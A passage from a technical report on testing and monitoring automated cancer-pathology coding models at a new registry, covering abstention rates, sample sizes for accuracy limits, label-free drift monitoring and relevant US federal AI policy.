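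The non-clinical study by Zheng and colleagues, described earlier, provides the best evidence on how the degree of difference between training text and new text affects abstention. Abstention helped a small language model trained on company filings when it was tested on financial news, but not when it was tested on tweets. The confidence score that worked best on familiar text also did not work best elsewhere. The probability of the model's whole output had an AUROC of 0.839 on filings but 0.626 on tweets. The AUROC for the probability of just the words in the extracted name fell less, from 0.801 to 0.721.

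The researchers suggest that the output format explains the difference. Their model wrote its answers in a fixed structure of brackets and labels. It gave these tokens a probability near 1 on any text, which kept the overall probability high even when the name was wrong. A registry that asks a language model for codes in a structured format could have the same problem.

Sharma and colleagues tested a different kind of change by including patients whose condition was not among the available diagnoses. For these patients' symptom descriptions, the simulation method spread probability almost evenly over the six options. Token probabilities stayed more concentrated, so a threshold on them would be more likely to accept a wrong answer. In a registry, the equivalent would be a report that needs a code missing from the model's list.

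These studies cover missing information, unfamiliar wording and missing codes, but not a registry that applies a different rule to familiar text. Language models might have an advantage at such a registry, because staff could write the local rule into the prompt instead of retraining the model. Nobody appears to have tested whether the model would then follow the rule reliably, or whether a threshold set under the old prompt would still give the same accuracy.

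## What to measure before using a model at a new registry

Frozen rules kept their accuracy in New Mexico but lost it at R4, so a registry cannot tell from those results how the rules will perform on its own reports. It can find out by hand coding a local test set. A reasonable set is about 1,300 reports, which would take one registrar about 43 hours at the two minutes per report that De Angeli and colleagues assume.

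### Setting up the test

The registry first freezes everything that affects the model's answers: the model, its thresholds, any prompt, and the software that extracts the text. The extraction software is included because Hands and colleagues saw an unchanged model give different output after software updates. The model then runs in the background, and its codes stay out of the registry's files. At a 2023 workshop, Seattle's representative asked SEER about doing this by freezing a test copy of the registry software and loading the same files into it as into the live system.

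The test reports should be recent and unfiltered, and come from every laboratory. If the registry plans to run a reportability filter before the coding model, the test should include the filter, since its mistakes also affect the final data.

Next, the registry draws two random samples, one from the reports the model would code without review and one from the rest. For hard tasks, a single random sample would contain few reports that the model codes. The DAC coded histology for only 15.7% of New Mexico's reports, so registrars there would have had to code about 6,400 randomly chosen reports to check 1,000 of the model's answers.

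Registrars should code both samples without seeing the model's answers. SEER's software normally shows them its suggestions, and a registrar who sees a plausible wrong code may accept it.

Each report needs more than one registrar. If registrars are about 97% accurate, as Peluso and colleagues assume, even a perfect model would seem to make errors on about 3% of reports. Reviewers can disagree more often than that. In the Kentucky review of 600 reports, one reviewer classed 247 as reportable and the other 219, so they disagreed on at least 28 reports (4.7%), even though the question had only two possible answers.

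To save work, a second registrar can code only the reports on which the model and the first registrar disagree, mixed with a random sample of those on which they agree. The second registrar should not know which answers came from the model. If the review included only disagreements, it could find cases where the model was wrongly marked as incorrect, but it would miss cases where the model and the first registrar made the same mistake.

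The registry must also decide what counts as correct. The final code for a tumor may depend on documents the model never receives. If the registry records both that code and the best code supported by the report alone, it can tell whether the model misread the report or the report lacked the answer.

### What each measurement adds

Suppose a registry receives 50,000 reports, and the model answers 30,000 of them. Registrars code 1,000 of the answered reports and find 20 errors. They also code 300 of the rejected reports, and the answer the model would have given is right on 210. The four main measurements are:

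- abstention rate: 20,000/50,000 = 40%
- retained accuracy: 980/1,000 = 98%
- accuracy on the rejected reports: 210/300 = 70%
- baseline accuracy: 0.6 × 98% + 0.4 × 70% = 86.8%

The last line weights each sample by its share of all reports. Pooling the 1,300 coded reports without weights would give 91.5%, because answered reports are overrepresented among them.

The abstention rate determines the staff's workload, and retained accuracy determines how many wrong codes enter the files for each report answered. These two measures alone can't show whether the reports are harder or the model is worse at choosing which ones to reject. Baseline accuracy helps distinguish the two, and the results from Utah and New Jersey are hard to interpret because they don't include it. Accuracy on the rejected reports measures how much of the manual work is avoidable in principle. If it were 95%, the threshold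 would probably be too strict.

The registry should calculate these numbers for each task and for all tasks jointly. The joint result matters most when the software enters a full set of codes, because one wrong field is enough to link a report to the wrong tumor.

Breakdowns can show problems that don't appear in the averages. A breakdown by laboratory can reveal an unfamiliar report format, and one by year can reveal a new coding rule or a change in text extraction. For cancer types, the registry needs two breakdowns. Grouping reports by the model's code shows how often each code is right when the model uses it. Grouping them by the registrar's code also shows which cancers the model never identifies, such as mixed ductal and lobular carcinoma in the 2025 DAC study.

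### Four possible outcomes

In the table below, accuracy has "held" if the test shows an error rate under 3%. Before the test, the registry should decide how large a rise in abstention counts as "higher", for example three percentage points.

| Abstention rate | Retained accuracy | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Held | Little relevant difference between registries, or differences that cancel out | Start automatic coding, check rare cancers and individual laboratories, and keep sampling |
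| Higher | Held | Unfamiliar wording or a harder case mix that lowers the model's confidence | Plan for the extra manual work, find the laboratories or cancers responsible, and consider retraining |
| Stable | Lower | A different coding rule, misleading wording, or more answers just above the threshold | Delay automatic coding and list the errors by code. Send affected codes to staff, or raise the threshold if the errors have low scores |
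| Higher | Lower | A large difference in wording or case mix, often with confidence scores that separate right from wrong answers less well | Keep coding by hand, test a stricter threshold, and retrain if it fails |

These causes are starting points for an investigation, since different shifts can produce the same pair of results. Abstention can also fall, as it did for subsite in California. A registry should treat a fall like a stable rate and judge the model by its retained accuracy.

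### How many reports to code

A sample with 2% errors does not prove that the true error rate is under 3%. The Clopper-Pearson method gives an exact upper limit for it. For *x* errors in *n* answered reports, the limit at 95% confidence is the error rate *p* that solves

Σ C(*n*, *i*) *p*ⁱ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summed from *i* = 0 to *x*

The left side is the probability of *x* or fewer errors if the true error rate is *p*. With no errors, the equation reduces to (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Since 0.97⁹⁸ is just over 0.05 and 0.97⁹⁹ is just under it, the registry needs 99 answered reports without an error to show a rate below 3%.

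The model passes with 20 errors in 1,000 reports, where the upper limit is 2.89%, but fails with 21, where the limit is 3.01%. The registry should choose the type of limit in advance, because many statistics programs report a two-sided 95% interval instead. For 20 errors, that interval runs from 1.2% to 3.07%, and the model would fail.

A small sample is also likely to fail a good model. The next table gives the chance of passing for two true error rates.

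| Answered reports coded | Most errors allowed | Chance of passing if the true error rate is 1% | Chance of passing if it is 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 0 | 37% | 14% |
| 300 | 3 | 65% | 15% |
| 500 | 8 | 93% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 20 | over 99% | 56% |
| 2,000 | 47 | over 99% | 88% |

A model with a true error rate of 2.5% would need to be tested on about 6,800 reports to have an 80% chance of passing. A registry that expects a result this close to the limit might do better to choose a stricter threshold before testing.

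The calculation assumes that reports are independent. That is nearly true of a random sample from a large feed, but consecutive reports may include several on the same tumor.

If a registry tests five tasks and activates each one separately, the chance of wrongly approving at least one can reach 25%. Using 99% confidence for each task keeps that chance to 5% at most, but the registry then needs 152 reports without an error, and 20 errors in 1,000 no longer pass. The registry does not need this correction if it activates the tasks only when all five pass.

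Most laboratories and rare cancers will have too few reports for the model to give 1,000 answers, but smaller samples can still reveal very high error rates. If the model answers 20 reports from one laboratory and gets them all right, its error rate there is below 14%, with 95% confidence. If a new report format caused errors in 30% of its answers, the chance of finding none in 20 would be less than one in 1,000.

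A reportability filter needs a separate calculation. Suppose it rejects 70,000 of 100,000 reports, and 25,000 of the 30,000 it passes are reportable. To miss no more than 1% of all reportable reports, it can wrongly reject about 250, or 0.36% of its rejections. To show this at 95% confidence, registrars would have to read about 830 randomly chosen rejections and find no reportable ones, or about 1,310 and find only one. The Kentucky review included 243 rejections. Its total of 600 reports was chosen for a different purpose, to detect whether the share of reportable reports was 44% or less instead of 50%.

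### Three ways to fix a failed test

| Remedy | Local labels needed | Effect on workload |
|---|---|---|
| Higher accuracy target on the training registries' data | None to set it, about 1,000 answered reports to check it | Rises |
| New threshold based on local labels | About 2,000 reports to choose it and a similar number to check it | Usually rises after a failed test, but can fall on tasks where local reports are easier |
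| Local retraining | Tens of thousands to more than a million reports, plus a new test | Can fall once the labeling is done |

Setting a higher target is the easiest remedy but the least certain to work. The R4 results suggest that a target of 98% might have been enough for site and laterality but not for histology or subsite. A registry would have to guess a target and then check it on labeled local reports.

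With local labels, the registry can choose the threshold directly. Suppose registrars code 4,000 random reports and the registry uses half of them to search for a threshold. On the other half, the old threshold gives 1,400 answers with 49 errors, or 3.5%. The new one gives 1,200 answers with 24 errors, or 2.0%, with an upper limit of 2.80%, so it passes. The abstention rate rises from 30% to 40%, so registrars have to code a third more reports by hand.

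The registry needs the second half because a search over many thresholds tends to find one that looks good by chance. It could instead use all the reports for both steps and require more confidence at each threshold it tries. *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2022) uses this approach to guarantee coverage. Its search halves the remaining range at every step, so with 1,000 reports it tries only ten thresholds. If the registry applied this method to error rates, it would allow each threshold a 0.5% chance of passing wrongly, and the smallest error-free sample that could pass would rise from 99 reports to 174.

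A new confidence threshold works only if the model's wrong answers still tend to score lower than its right ones. It helps little when the registry follows a different coding rule, because the model can be very confident in a code that the registry no longer uses. The registry can instead send every report given that code to staff, as SEER's software already allows for chosen combinations of site and histology.

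Retraining can adapt a model to a new registry's wording and coding rules if the local labels are consistent. Kentucky used about 1.4 million reports, and Newfoundland and Labrador fine-tuned an existing model with 31,694. Both were training filters with two possible answers, and a model that chooses among hundreds of histology codes would probably need more examples. The retrained model also needs new thresholds and a new test because its confidence scores will differ from the old model's.

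### Monitoring without labels

After the test, a registry can monitor the model every day with little extra effort, because SEER's software makes the model's predictions available as soon as a report is loaded. The simplest check is the abstention rate. If it is normally 30%, it should stay between about 27% and 33% in most batches of 1,000 independent reports. A rate outside that range suggests that the reports have changed. *WILDS* (2020), which presents data sets for studying real distribution shifts, notes that desired abstention rates are difficult to maintain under such shifts.

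This check detects harmful changes only if they push confidence scores across the threshold. In the earlier example of a calibrated model, many scores fell from 0.99 to 0.95 without crossing it, so errors rose and abstention did not. Bar-Shalom and colleagues instead track coverage at several thresholds. At a threshold of 0.97, coverage in that example would have fallen from 35% to 14%. Their method raises an alarm when coverage in a recent window of data breaks limits calculated from the original data. In tests on images with changes ranging from simple noise to deliberate manipulation, it was more powerful overall than the existing methods they tried.

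A registry can also compare the full distributions of scores. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test uses the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

*D* = max |F_training(*s*) − F_new(*s*)|

Here F(*s*) is the share of reports with a score of *s* or less. With 1,000 reports from each registry, a gap of more than about 6 percentage points would rarely occur by chance. With 400,000 from each, 0.3 points would be enough, so a large registry will get alarms for differences that have no practical effect. The test assumes that scores change when accuracy does, so it fails if new wording leads the model to give wrong answers with the same confidence as before.

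Neither check estimates accuracy. The usual estimate is the model's average confidence, adjusted to match its accuracy on labeled data from the training registries. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, argue that one adjustment for all classes is not enough, because models tend to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones.

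In an invented example, a model codes 900 reports as common histologies, with average confidence of 95% and accuracy of 93%. It codes another 100 as rare histologies, with average confidence of 50% and accuracy of 68%. Overall confidence and accuracy are both 90.5%, so the model looks well calibrated. At a new registry, 30% of its answers are rare codes. If confidence and accuracy within each group stay the same, average confidence falls to 81.5% and overall accuracy to 85.5%, so average confidence now underestimates accuracy by four points.

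Li and colleagues adjust confidence separately for each class, which would remove the error in this example. They report a 43% reduction in estimation error on real-world classification tasks, but they tested the method on images, mainly with changes in how the images were taken. The method assumes that predictions of the same class with the same confidence are equally likely to be correct at both institutions, and misleading wording can make that assumption false.

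Without labels, ranking models may be easier than measuring one model's accuracy. *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift* (2026) ranks six chest X-ray models for use at hospitals that supplied no labels. In the best case, the ranking had a correlation of 0.943 with the true ranking, meaning that only two neighboring models were swapped. Such a ranking could help a registry choose a model to test, but the best of the six may still be less than 97% accurate.

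*Weighted conformal prediction* comes closest to a guarantee. Ordinary conformal prediction gives each report a set of possible codes and uses labeled data to make the sets large enough that, for example, 97% contain the right code. The weighted version gives more influence to labeled reports that resemble those at the new registry. Each one gets the weight

*w*(*x*) = q(*x*) / p(*x*)

where p(*x*) and q(*x*) are the probabilities of the text *x* at the training registries and the new one. A developer can estimate this ratio from unlabeled reports by training a second classifier to tell which registry a report came from.

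The method assumes strict *covariate shift*, in which the mix of texts changes but the probability of each code for a given text does not. A different coding rule violates this assumption, and a change in case mix may too. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) describes pure *label shift* as a change only in class probabilities. Under label shift, a vague report can become more likely to describe a rare cancer even though its text is the same.

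Pathology reports also make the weights hard to estimate. If the second classifier can identify a report's registry from laboratory names and headings, it may give almost every report from the training registries a weight near zero. If 1% of 100,000 labeled reports share all the weight equally, the effective sample size is 1,000. There are no labeled examples to weight for report formats that never appeared at the training registries.

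Even a valid guarantee may not cover what a registry needs, because it applies to all the sets together. Suppose 970 of 1,000 sets contain the right code, and the software enters a code only for the 300 reports whose set contains only one code. If all 30 sets that lack the right code are among those 300, 10% of the codes the software enters are wrong.

None of these methods can detect a new coding rule that leaves the reports and scores unchanged, so the registry has to keep coding a random sample by hand. The sample should include the reports for which the model is most confident, because a new rule for familiar text could affect them. SEER's 2023 quality-control sample left those reports out.

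### What the rules require

De Angeli and colleagues report that in 2022 five registries required 97% accuracy on a standard test set. That is a sensible minimum, but it does not replace a local test, because accuracy can fall when a model moves to another registry, as it did at R4.

Federal rules add little for this use. The US Department of Health and Human Services lists MOSSAIC in its published inventory of AI uses (HHS, 2024). The entry, *NCI-DOE Collaboration, MOSSAIC project*, gives "Neither" as the answer to whether the system affects rights or safety.

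In April 2025 the White House budget office issued a memorandum, Vought (2025), *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, that replaced the policy defining those categories. It has a single category, "high-impact", for AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety. The memorandum presumes that health care uses such as patient diagnosis, treatment and the medical functions of devices are high-impact, but it does not list registry coding.

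According to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact'*, HHS labeled only two of its nearly 450 AI uses "high impact" in its 2025 inventory. One checks the identity of people who apply to sponsor unaccompanied children, and the other applies identity-proofing rules for the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services. MOSSAIC was not one of them. Policy analysts told FedScoop that they doubted the low count, but leaving MOSSAIC out is defensible because its codes are mainly used for statistics, not to decide a patient's care.

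The memorandum requires federal agencies to test high-impact systems before use, assess their effects, monitor them and train the people who operate them. These duties do not apply to MOSSAIC under its current classification, and the memorandum does not govern state registries' own decisions. Registries could still follow its advice for agencies without access to a model's code, which is to query the service and observe its outputs, or give the vendor test data. The memorandum also warns that a significant change in where or how a system is used can make earlier evaluations misleading.

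Reporting guidelines help readers judge a study by listing what researchers should describe about their data, methods and results. TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024, is a 27-item checklist for studies of clinical prediction models. TRIPOD-LLM, published in 2025, adapts it to language models and covers tasks such as text classification. Neither sets a minimum accuracy or an acceptable abstention rate, and neither is a legal condition for using a model at a registry.

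In both the United States and the European Union, software can be a medical device if its maker intends it for purposes such as diagnosing or treating patients. A program that only codes reports for population statistics probably falls outside both definitions. If a company sold the same model to hospitals to help doctors diagnose cancer or choose a treatment, the model could count as a device, and the company might then need evidence of safety and performance that no regulator asks of a registry. Ding and colleagues wrote in 2026 that systematic validation and transparent oversight were still "urgently needed" for registries.
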